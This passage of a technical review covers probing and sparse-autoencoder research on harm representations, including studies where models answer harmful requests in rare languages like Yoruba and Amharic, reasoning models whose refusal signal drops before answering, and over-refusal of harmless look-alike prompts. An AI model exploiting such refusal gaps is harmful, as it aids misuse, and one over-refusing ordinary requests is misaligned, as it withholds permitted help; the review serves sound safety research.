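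The model may still answer correctly when a relation appears too rarely to reach the threshold for a clean linear representation. Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and editing worked for 44 percent of them. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84 percent of the time when given five examples first.

### Neurons for rare tokens

Language models also seem to process rare tokens differently from common ones. In *Distributed Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) fixed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models at their average values, one at a time, and measured how much the loss on rare tokens changed. About 1 percent of the neurons had a larger effect than the smooth decline across the other influential neurons would predict. No such group stood out for common tokens.

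Liu, Wang and Li reported in *Emergent Specialization* (2025) that 1.7 percent of the neurons in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters belonged to this group, which formed gradually during training. The neurons are scattered through the layer and tend to activate together. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, Liu (2025) likewise found no separate module for rare tokens and no attention heads that preferentially sent information to these neurons.

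These neurons probably don't represent individual rare tokens. The 410-million-parameter model has only about 70 of them, far fewer than the number of rare tokens, and their shared activity suggests a general adjustment for rare tokens. Such an adjustment could make a rare token more likely without helping the model choose between two of them. Liu and colleagues also excluded the rarest tokens, which behaved inconsistently and whose representations are most at risk of merging.

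### What sparse autoencoders miss

A sparse autoencoder is a tool that splits a model's activations into a large number of candidate concepts, again called features. It approximates each activation vector x as a sum of a few learned directions:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where x is the model's activation vector, x̂ is its reconstruction, and fᵢ and dᵢ are the strength and direction of feature i. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the strengths at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

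Templeton and colleagues found features for common concepts but not for many rarer ones. For example, they found features for some of San Francisco's neighborhoods, but none for smaller places such as individual coffee shops or street intersections. They estimated that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens might take about a billion features.

This happens because the autoencoder has a fixed number of features and is trained to reduce average error. Giving a feature to a concept found in one token per billion reduces that error a millionth as much as giving it to an equally strong concept found in one per thousand. Even if the model represents the rare concept perfectly, the autoencoder will use the feature for something else. Researchers have found more biology features by training an autoencoder on more biology text, without changing the model.

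An autoencoder can also lose a weak concept, however common it is. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length s to the activations, at right angles to everything else, and the autoencoder has a feature with a direction of length 1 for it. The best activation f for that feature minimizes (s − f)² + λf, where λ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, so f = s − λ/2. If s is below λ/2, the best activation is zero, and the feature never activates.

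A larger autoencoder helps less than its size suggests. In the one with 34 million features, 65 percent of them never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, 2025) shows that a single concept that varies continuously can also take up a great many features, leaving other concepts undiscovered. Whether this happens in practice is unsettled.

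The rare features that an autoencoder does find are not very reliable either. *Position* (2025), which argues for more consistent autoencoders, reports that how consistently a feature recurs across training runs depends on its frequency. In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, more than half of the features activated on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these rare features detected the same direction. One input activated 95 percent of them at once, so hundreds of rare features may be duplicates of a single feature.

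A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent a hazard. A probe trained on labelled examples is a better test, because the researcher chooses how many examples of the hazard to include and the probe's single direction is fitted only to that hazard.

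## What probes find when models fail on rare harmful requests

Suppose a probe gives every request a harm score. Harmful requests score around 2 and harmless ones around 0, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the model refuses any request that scores above 1.5. Users then send the same requests in a language that is rare in the training data. The table shows what happens if every score falls by 1, and if only the scores of harmful requests do.

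| | AUC | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common language | 0.92 | 69% | 7% |
| Rare language, all scores fall by 1 | 0.92 | 31% | 0.6% |
| Rare language, only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.76 | 31% | 7% |

When all the scores fall together, their order doesn't change, so the AUC stays the same. The harm signal is intact, but the readout has failed. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would fix the readout completely.

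When only the harmful scores fall, the representation itself has weakened, and the scores for harmful and harmless requests overlap more. A threshold of 0.5 would again raise refusal of harmful requests to 69 percent, but the model would also refuse 31 percent of harmless ones.

### Refusals and harm scores in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for such a shift in three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl. Ten languages had more than 1 percent each, seven had between 0.1 and 1 percent, and six had less than 0.1 percent (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). They gave each model the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless test requests in every language, machine-translated from English. The table shows how often the models refused.

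| Model | Harmful, common languages | Harmful, medium | Harmful, rare | Harmless, common | Harmless, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 0.9% | 13.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 1.7% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 0.6% | 5.9% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 1.1% | 9.9% |

To measure harm scores, they averaged each model's activations separately for harmful and harmless prompts in the ten common languages, and took the difference between the two averages as a harm direction. A prompt's score is how far its activation extends in that direction. The scores still separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare languages, which weren't used to find the direction. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above 0.5 in all of them, even where a model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful prompts.

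The harmful prompts also scored lower in the rare languages, as in the example above. Refusals rose when the researchers strengthened the harm signal inside the models and fell when they weakened it, so the models use this signal when refusing. Prompts in rare languages needed a larger boost to reach their peak refusal rate.

GPT-4o-mini judged which replies were refusals. Human annotators checked 600 replies in the rare languages and agreed with it on 92.5 percent of them. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o-mini counted a reply as a refusal and the annotators did not, so the true refusal rate in rare languages is probably somewhat below 43.9 percent. Using a second automatic judge, which covered four of the six rare languages, changed each model's measured average refusal rate on harmful prompts by less than four percentage points in both common and rare languages. The AUCs don't depend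 on either judge because they use the test set's own labels.

### Calibrating on a few examples

If harm scores in a rare language are shifted but still mostly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a few labelled examples should be enough to find a better threshold. Aziz and colleagues found that even one or two harmful and harmless examples per language often helped.

Their full method replaces the single harm direction with a classifier that uses ten directions from the common languages. They set its threshold with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the rare language. As the model generates a reply, the method strengthens the harm signal if the classifier labels the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise. They compared the method with two earlier ones, CAST and AdaSteer, which also adjust activations during generation. Selectivity is the refusal rate for harmful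 prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points.

| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| New classifier, no rare-language examples | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| New classifier, 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |
| CAST, 32 examples per class | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer, 32 examples per class | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |

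CAST was no more selective than the unmodified models, and AdaSteer refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The new method did best in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and language. The benefit of rare-language examples differed by model. Llama's selectivity fell from 26.6 to 19.0 without them and rose to 41.5 with them.

Such a large gain from 64 examples is good evidence of a readout failure, since it would be hard to teach a model a new concept of harm with so few. But the repaired models still refused only 67.2 percent of harmful prompts in the rare languages, while unmodified models refused 87.9 percent in the common ones.

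The remaining failures had different causes in different models. Of the 315 harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse, the classifier had mislabelled 295 as harmless. Qwen failed to refuse 1,281, and the classifier had correctly labelled 869 of those as harmful. More than half of the harmful Amharic prompts given to Qwen got the correct label and the stronger harm signal but no refusal. A better threshold wouldn't fix these cases. Some of the replies may not be harmful, because the judge was told to count garbled text as a non-refusal.

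### Evidence that harm representations are weaker

Other researchers attribute the same gap to weaker representations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, created the multilingual test set that Aziz and colleagues later extended. They found that the models' representations of harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate clusters in English but less distinct ones in other languages. The harmful prompts that the models answered fell between the two clusters.

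They measured the separation with silhouette scores. For each prompt, let a be its average distance to prompts in its own cluster and b its average distance to prompts in the other cluster. The silhouette score is the average of (b − a)/max(a, b) over all prompts. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that overlap heavily.

| Model | English | German | Yoruba | Harmful requests answered: English | German | Yoruba |
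|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 1.9% | 3.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 9.6% | 13.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 56.6% |

English has the highest separation between harmful and harmless prompts in every model, but Yoruba fits poorly with the explanation that models fail where separation is low. In Llama and Qwen, the Yoruba clusters are better separated than the German ones, yet both models answered harmful requests far more often in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts lying unusually close together, which raises the score even when they are not far from the harmless ones.

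Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found a closer match in a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Separation was 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. The model answered 4.9 percent of harmful requests in English, 24.7 percent in Belarusian, and between 61.5 and 92 percent in the other three. However, Ivanova measured separation at only one layer, and the signal in Bashkir and Tajik seems to be strongest at other layers. Machine translation may also have been worse for these languages.

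In *The Hidden Space of Safety*, Verma and Bharadwaj (2025) report large differences in how seven models internally represent common and rare languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* attributes safety failures in rare languages to models representing harmful and harmless prompts too similarly.

The same representations can have a low silhouette score and a high probe AUC, because the silhouette score also reflects variation unrelated to harm. If the harm scores in the opening example were one of 100 dimensions, and both groups varied equally in the other 99, the silhouette score would be only about 0.01, but a probe that used the harm dimension would still have an AUC of 0.92. A low silhouette score is therefore weak evidence that the harm signal is missing.

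### Whether the shift is a partial loss

An AUC of 0.85 still leaves considerable overlap between the scores of harmful and harmless requests. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with equal spread, their averages are about 1.5 standard deviations apart. A model that used these scores to refuse 90 percent of harmful requests would also refuse 43 percent of harmless ones. At an AUC of 0.99, it would refuse only 2 percent of harmless requests.

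The refusal rates also suggest that scores did not all fall equally in rare languages. The average refusal rate for harmless prompts rose from 1.1 to 9.9 percent, whereas an equal fall would have lowered it. Yoruba accounts for part of the increase, but the average for the other five rare languages was still 6.5 percent.

The lost separation can be roughly estimated from the average refusal rates. If refusal depends on a single score that is normally distributed with equal spread for harmful and harmless prompts, the gap between the two shrank from about 3.5 standard deviations in the common languages to 1.1 in the rare ones. The gap in harm scores was at least 1.5 standard deviations in most languages.

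By this estimate, both the representation and the readout got worse. In the rare languages, harm scores separate harmful from harmless prompts better than refusals do, but less well than refusals do in the common languages. The estimate combines different models and languages, and a model may refuse a harmless prompt for other reasons, such as not understanding it. I still think a decline in both fits the results better than a pure shift does.

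Aziz and colleagues make the more limited claim, supported by their results, that a complete absence of harm information can't explain many of these failures. They acknowledge that some languages may need better representations.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A readout can fail in this way only if recognizing harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside the model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give causal evidence for this separation in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. When they shifted activations along a harm direction, models came to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting activations along a refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgment of harm. Their summary on the forum LessWrong adds that a model may refuse an instruction it judges harmless, which is one way over-refusal can arise.

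*HARC* (2026) proposes a training method to link the two signals. It reports that they diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and that a similar structure appears in five model families.

The two signals may also come from different stages of training. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) followed moral representations through the training of OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. A probe recognized moral content with 100 percent accuracy at all 25 checkpoints. The main moral directions formed during pretraining, and the first round of fine-tuning rotated them by about 40 degrees but otherwise left them intact. The refusal direction, by contrast, mostly formed after pretraining, and its cosine similarity with the nearest earlier equivalent was only 0.155.

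Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the moral representation between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping more of it changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusals stopped growing at about the level a single harm direction could produce. Most of the moral information the probe could find therefore had little effect on refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, refusals drew on broader moral content.

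This suggests how a model might fail to refuse a request involving a rare hazard. The model could learn about the hazard in pretraining, but safety training might tie refusal to a narrow harm signal that common examples trigger and the rare hazard doesn't. However, none of these experiments tested a rare hazard, and moral judgment is different from knowing that a mixture of chemicals is toxic.

### Refusal signals in reasoning models

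The readout can also fail on requests that aren't rare. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a linear probe on 256 examples to predict refusal from the last layer's activations at the final token. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. They then applied it at every token of the models' thinking about harmful requests.

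In the models with poor safety records, the refusal score rose during thinking and levelled off about as high as in safer models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens before the answer, a fixed sequence of markers. The safer models showed little or no drop.

The drop is expected, because a model's activations just before it answers a harmful request must reflect that it is about to comply. The high score during the thinking is more informative but harder to interpret. The refusals in the probe's training data came from harmful requests and the other examples came from ordinary chats, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful topics as well as refusal. Either way, the models had relevant information before the answer that did not lead them to refuse.

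Yin and colleagues traced much of the drop to a few attention heads. Switching some of these off reduced the rate of harmful answers to below 10 percent. They also tried further training on the requests with the largest drops. The table compares this with training on the full set of about 40,000 safety examples, for two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

| Training | Harmful answers, 8B model | Harmful answers, 7B model |
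|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| Full set | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 700 selected examples | 5.0% | 3.0% |

These figures are for direct harmful requests. On requests whose purpose was disguised, the 700 examples reduced harmful answers from 19 percent in one model and 38 percent in the other to 6 percent in both. Such a large effect from so few examples suggests that the models already had most of what they needed to avoid harmful answers. But the main comparison doesn't include 700 randomly chosen examples, so it is unclear how much the selection mattered.

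### What a harm probe measures

A probe can score highly even when the model doesn't represent harm. The harmful and harmless prompts often come from different collections, which a probe can learn to tell apart by topic or wording. A probe trained on many labelled examples can also learn the task itself. It might learn to combine a substance and a quantity into a sign of danger, even if the model represents both but never connects them.

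*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tested 38 ways of detecting harm from the activations of 15 models. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, these methods had AUCs of at least 0.998, but a simple classifier that used only the words and word pairs in each prompt scored 0.96 to 0.98.

They then tested prompts rewritten to have misleading wording. Some were harmful requests in slang or with a persuasive justification, and others were harmless requests with violent words added. With 2,000 training examples per class, a linear probe scored 0.81, the word-based classifier scored 0.75, and a classifier using a separate model's sentence embeddings scored 0.79. The activations added little information beyond what was in the text. However, the linear probe did clearly better than the embedding classifier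 on harmful requests with a persuasive justification.

The results also depended on where in the prompt the researchers read the activations. At the end of the user's request, the harm score was a weak predictor of whether that particular model would refuse. Just before the reply, one method caught 44 percent of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32 percent at the same rate of false alarms. However, that method's score closely followed each model's own refusal decision, and part of the apparent gain came from undercounted refusals. The researchers had identified refusals by searching for standard phrases, and in a check of 135 replies that the search had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help.

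These findings weaken the evidence from rare languages somewhat. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so topic probably contributed to the AUCs. Their probe can't have learned the task in Khmer, because its direction came from other languages, but it may still respond to subjects such as weapons and fraud in any language. They also read activations at the end of the prompt, where a harm score may include a tendency to refuse that is too weak to produce a refusal. In that case the failure would still be in the readout, but the AUC would be weaker evidence that the model recognizes harm independently of refusing.

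### Probing with few harmful examples

When hazards are rare, researchers may also have few examples to test a probe on. Suppose a probe's true AUC is 0.85 and its scores for hazardous and harmless prompts are normally distributed with equal spread. With 10 hazardous and 500 harmless test prompts, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the measured AUC could easily be 0.75 or 0.95. With 572 hazardous prompts, the margin is about 0.02. Adding more harmless prompts to the smaller test hardly helps, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 10 hazardous ones.

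A probe can also fail because its *training* data contains too few harmful examples. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that try to extract a model's own judgments without labelled examples. One of them, contrast-consistent search, adds "Yes" to one copy of a question and "No" to another, then looks for a direction along which the two copies' activations get confident, opposite scores.

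The task was to distinguish malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones, using training sets in which 50, 99 or 100 percent of the sequences were safe. With 99 or 100 percent, none of the unsupervised methods had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers was larger reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on the command data.

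Imbalance can be a problem partly because these probes first subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No", to remove the difference between the two words. Suppose the question is whether a sequence is suspicious, and the model's activation includes +1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false.

- **50 percent safe.** "Yes" is true half of the time, so the average is 0. Subtracting it leaves −1 for safe sequences and +1 for malicious ones.
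- **99 percent safe.** The average is −0.98. Subtracting it leaves −0.02 for safe sequences and +1.98 for malicious ones, so the signal almost disappears from 99 percent of the training data.
- **100 percent safe.** The average is −1, and subtracting it leaves 0 for every sequence.

This doesn't explain all of the results. On mathematics problems, contrast-consistent search did much worse when every solution in the training set was correct, as expected. But when every solution was wrong, it did at least as well as it did with a balanced set.

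The language models and their representations of malicious commands stayed the same across these training sets, which were used only to train the probe. A low probe score for a rare hazard may therefore reflect too few examples for the probe rather than a weak representation in the model. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed, because people use unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the results.

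### From rare languages to rare hazards

A model asked for a phishing email in Yoruba was trained on many English examples of the same hazard. If it connects the Yoruba words to the same internal concepts, it can use a harm representation it learned from English. But when a request in English describes an unusual hazard, the model may never have learned that the hazard is dangerous. Evidence from rare languages therefore shows that a readout can fail when the model already has the concept of harm, but not that the model has that concept for every rare hazard.

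The closest evidence on unusual hazards comes from a further test by Aziz and colleagues on IndoSafety, a set of harmful requests in Indonesian and three regional languages. It includes 1,316 requests about local sensitivities, such as regional separatism. Their classifier missed 2.4 to 3.3 percent of these, compared with roughly 5 percent of the whole set. Despite the stronger harm signal, the models often failed to refuse requests that the classifier had recognized as harmful. This happened with 49.8 percent of the local requests and 37.8 percent of the whole set for Llama, and with 39.4 and 27.9 percent for Qwen.

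This looks like a readout failure on unusual content, but nobody measured how often these subjects appeared in training. A classifier can also achieve a low miss rate by labeling too much as harmful, and the harmless prompts in this test came from a different collection. Most of the remaining errors involved privacy, misleading information and overreliance on chatbots. Those requests are less direct than requests for weapons, so their wording may explain the errors better than their rarity does.

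None of these probe studies varies how often a particular hazard appears in training, and possibly no published study does. The toxicity experiment by Li and colleagues varied only the amount of a broad category of text, and the amounts were very large.

To test directly whether the readout or the representation is at fault, researchers could train copies of one model on safety data with 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of a single hazard, keeping everything else the same. They would then probe each copy on several hundred new prompts about that hazard, mixed with harmless prompts on the same subject and prompts about another rare hazard. Copies trained on fewer examples would refuse less often in either case, but their AUCs would fall only if the representation were at fault.

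## How repetitive refusal training blurs requests

A model that learns to refuse "How do I blow up a house?" may also refuse "How do I blow up a balloon?" Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, produced this error in a Llama model. The harmless request is the unusual case here. It shares its wording with dangerous requests, and the model treats it as one of them.

If this were minority collapse, the number of training examples should be what matters. The evidence points more towards how alike the refusals are.

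### Repetition in safety data

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared about 100,000 replies from each of three safety datasets with 100,000 replies from general instruction data.

| Replies | Token entropy | Two-word sequences that are distinct |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 9.18 | 4.8% |
| Tulu 3, safety part | 10.05 | 10.3% |
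| WildGuardMix | 11.11 | 15.2% |
| General instructions | 12.05 | 20.5% |

Token entropy measures how hard it is to guess a token drawn at random from the replies. An entropy of 12.05 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 4,200 equally common tokens, and 9.18 bits to choosing among about 580. The paper's main comparison is between these two values, but the lower one comes from the most repetitive of the three safety datasets. WildGuardMix is much closer to ordinary text.

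Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on mixtures containing between 0 and 100 percent safety data. Their tool, FlowLens, collects every layer's activations at the last token of each prompt and finds the three directions along which they vary most. They compared the third direction in each model with the same direction in the model trained without safety data. The cosine between the two fell to 0.85 at 40 percent safety data and 0.75 at 100 percent. False refusals on XSTest rose from 63 percent without safety data to 84 percent at the first of these levels and 97 percent at the second.

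The researchers conclude that repetitive data distorts the activations and that the distortion causes false refusals. The experiment doesn't establish either step. The model already had a false refusal rate of 63 percent with no safety data, so most of the problem had another cause. A larger share of safety data also means that the training data contains more repetition, more refusals and less general data.

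Their remedy adds a term to the training loss:

L = −(σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

The σ's are the singular values of the activations in a block of middle layers, so the fraction is the share of variation that lies along the k strongest directions. As printed, the term favors concentrated variation in training, because L falls from −0.6 to −0.9 if the share rises from 60 to 90 percent. The body of the paper also describes it this way, but the abstract calls it a penalty on concentration, and the paper attributes false refusals to too much concentration.

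The results are good, though the explanation is unclear. The one-billion-parameter model handled 86 percent of harmless XSTest prompts correctly, up from 51 percent, and an eight-billion-parameter model handled 89 percent, up from 56 percent. According to the introduction, 98 percent of unsafe prompts were still rejected. The smaller model scored 84 to 100 percent on four safety tests, higher than before on each.

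### The same examples with different wording

Kim and Kim separated the effect of repetition from the effect of quantity. They fine-tuned models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe replies. Each safe reply opened with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then gave a reason. They changed only the opening and kept the requests and reasons the same. The table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts the models answered after this training.

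| Opening of the safe replies | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard refusal | 39% | 49% |
| "Thank you for asking!" | 44% | 55% |
| One of 15 differently worded refusals | 55% | 63% |
| None, only the reason | 71% | 75% |

The number of examples never changed, so the jump from 39 to 55 percent in Llama must come from the wording. Even a friendly opening did harm when every safe reply began with it. But Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B answered more harmless prompts after training with the fixed friendly opening (51 and 54 percent) than with the 15 varied refusals (44 and 43 percent). In those two models, opening with any refusal seems to have mattered more than repeating the same words.

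Dropping the refusal reduced safety only slightly. In one test, Llama answered 2 percent of the harmful requests with or without it. In another, the share rose from 2 percent to 6 percent when the refusal was dropped.

Llama also answered more of the harmless prompts when each reason named the request, as in "Counterfeiting money is illegal", than when the reasons were generic (80 percent versus 66 percent). This fits the theoretical prediction that representations of contexts with the same continuation become more similar, although Kim and Kim did not test whether the representations had moved apart.

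They also tested whether a model ties its refusals to particular words. After training in which only the roughly 51 replies to requests containing "shoot" opened with a refusal, Llama answered 72 percent of harmless "shoot" questions, down from 88 percent. When the refusals were attached to other words instead, it still answered 88 to 90 percent. The pattern was less clear for "money", where the share of harmless questions answered fell from 60 percent to 42 percent or lower, regardless of which word the refusals were attached to. Each percentage is based on only 50 questions.

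*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports a related pattern in models' activations. The study used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training requests, leaving only innocuous text. Harmless questions that models wrongly refused had activations closer to those of the leftover text than the questions that models answered did.

### Why refusals spread to similar requests

The gradient of a training example is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on that example fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. If two examples have similar gradients, a step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other, so teaching a model to refuse one prompt can also teach it to refuse the other.

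Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this similarity while fine-tuning models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. They used 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmless look-alikes and 25 ordinary prompts, and considered only the first token of the reply. The similarity between harmful prompts and look-alikes was high from the start and hardly changed during training. Refusal training therefore didn't create the similarity, which Lu and colleagues trace to the base model.

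One proposed remedy adds a stage before safety training that uses 500 harmful prompts and 250 harmless look-alikes. This stage pushes the two groups' middle-layer activations apart so that later refusal training has less effect on the look-alikes.

### Overlap in the deeper layers

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tracks harmful requests and harmless look-alikes through the 32 layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In two-dimensional plots of the activations at the last token, the two groups are distinguishable at layer 13 and overlap more and more in later layers.

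Such plots are weak evidence, because groups that overlap in two dimensions can be far apart in others. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar overlap in the last layer of Llama3-8B, but the two dimensions it plots account for only 47 percent of the variation.

Chen and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes on the full activations of 200 harmful requests and 200 look-alikes. The probes' AUC rose from 0.61 at layer 1 to 0.86 at layer 13, then fell to 0.68 at layer 29, so the distinction gets weaker but doesn't disappear.

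This loss occurs from one layer to the next in a finished model, whereas minority collapse occurs during training. It may also result partly from over-refusal. In deeper layers, activations at the last token increasingly reflect the model's next word, so two prompts that will both get "I cannot" should look more alike there, regardless of what the model has detected about them.

Zhang and colleagues report that probes classify look-alikes as malicious in three models. They trained the probes on 100 malicious and 100 ordinary prompts, but no look-alikes. A probe could separate those two groups by alarming vocabulary alone, and it would then classify look-alikes as malicious too. Chen and colleagues ran the relevant test by using probes to separate harmful requests from look-alikes directly, and these probes worked fairly well at layer 13.

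### How harmful examples favor refusal

Chen and colleagues next computed a gradient for each harmful training example and looked for directions the gradients share. They call the space spanned by the ten strongest directions the refusal subspace. To test whether identical-sounding refusals explain the concentration, they compared three groups of 200 examples. The first and second groups used the same set of refusals, and the second and third used the same prompts.

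| Prompts and replies | Gradient energy in the top ten directions | After subtracting the group's average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Ordinary prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| Ordinary prompts, helpful replies | 29% | 24% |

Giving ordinary prompts refusals instead of helpful replies raised the concentration from 29 to 57 percent. Repetitive refusals therefore explain a good part of the concentration. Harmful prompts increase it further, possibly because they resemble one another.

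Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which these gradients push a look-alike towards refusal. For a harmless prompt x, let m be the model's preference for refusing:

m = log p(refusal | x) − log p(helpful reply | x)

Three gradients are involved. The average gradient of the harmful examples is ḡ. The look-alike has gradient g when its target is the helpful reply and g′ when its target is a refusal. A training step on the harmful examples changes the weights by −ηḡ, where η is the learning rate. Because each loss is −log p, the step changes m by approximately

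η(g′ − g) · ḡ.

The preference for refusing grows if ḡ overlaps more with g′ than with g. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector inside the refusal subspace. The dot product then splits into a part inside the subspace and a part outside it:

A = P(g′ − g) · Pḡ

R = (I − P)(g′ − g) · (I − P)ḡ

The proposition is that if A > |R| and the learning rate is small enough, the step increases m. Under the first condition, the push towards refusal inside the subspace (A) is too large for the effect outside it (R) to cancel. For example, if A is 5 and R is −3, the total is 2 and the model becomes more inclined to refuse. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the total is also positive when A is 1 and R is 2.

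Chen and colleagues checked the condition on 200 held-out look-alikes in three models, after each of five passes over the training data. It held for 70 to 84 percent of them. The refusal subspace contained 82 to 89 percent of the energy of ḡ, but the median ratio of A to |R| was only about 1.2, so the effects outside the subspace were nearly as large as those inside it. The predicted changes in m correlated only weakly with the actual changes, at 0.24 to 0.37, so the calculation is a poor guide to which prompts will move most.

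### Changing the gradients of look-alikes

The obvious fix is to give harmful examples less weight. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it made the models less safe. Their own method, GOAL, leaves the harmful gradients alone and changes those of the look-alikes, which the training data pairs with helpful replies. It replaces each look-alike's gradient g with

g − Pg,

which removes the part inside the refusal subspace.

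Removing Pg can help even though g is the gradient that teaches the model to answer, because a step towards the helpful reply can also make a refusal more likely if the two replies have similar gradients. Removing Pg reduces the preference for refusing when Pg · Pg′ > ‖Pg‖², which means that the step inside the subspace would promote the refusal more than the helpful reply. The inequality held for 70 to 76 percent of held-out look-alikes. Removing Pg leaves in place the push from the harmful examples, which Proposition 1 describes.

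GOAL also has a contrastive term, which makes the last-layer activations of harmful requests and look-alikes less similar. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of look-alikes answered, and the last two give the percentage of responses to harmful requests that were safe.

| Training | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | OKTest | JailbreakBench | Four other safety tests |
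|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 96 | 99.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 89.8 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 96 | 97.9 |
| Half weight on harmful examples | 89.8 | 68.6 | 96.7 | 86 | 87.8 |
| Projection only | 92.0 | 72.0 | 94.0 | 95 | 98.1 |
| GOAL (projection and contrastive term) | 95.1 | 77.0 | 97.0 | 96 | 98.6 |

Halving the weight of harmful examples reduced safe responses by about ten percentage points on both measures. The projection alone barely reduced them. The choice of which subspace to remove also mattered. With a random subspace of the same size removed, the model answered only 84.9 percent of XSTest prompts, fewer than after ordinary fine-tuning.

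Most of the improvement on these three tests came from ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same 500 examples, including 100 look-alikes with helpful replies. GOAL added 5 to 11 points. In the same comparison, Lu and colleagues' contrastive stage beat ordinary fine-tuning on only two of five over-refusal tests. Qwen3-8B, a newer model, already answered 96.0 percent of XSTest before this training, and GOAL raised that to 98.7 percent.

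The answers were also useful. Human annotators judged replies to 200 look-alike requests and classed 10.0 percent as refusals with GOAL, compared with 21.5 percent after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Giving less weight to the most similar examples

Zhang and colleagues do reduce the weight of harmful examples, but selectively. Their training pushes the model's representations of harmful text away from what they originally were, and it does so less strongly for harmful text that resembles look-alikes. Within each batch, the weight of harmful example i is proportional to

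exp(−cᵢ/T),

where cᵢ is the cosine between its representation and the average look-alike, and T controls how uneven the weights are. If two harmful examples have cosines of 0.8 and 0.2 and T is 0.5, they get weights of 0.23 and 0.77.

They also insert the start of a harmful answer before the refusal in each refusal example. The model then learns to refuse based on more evidence of harm than the prompt alone provides.

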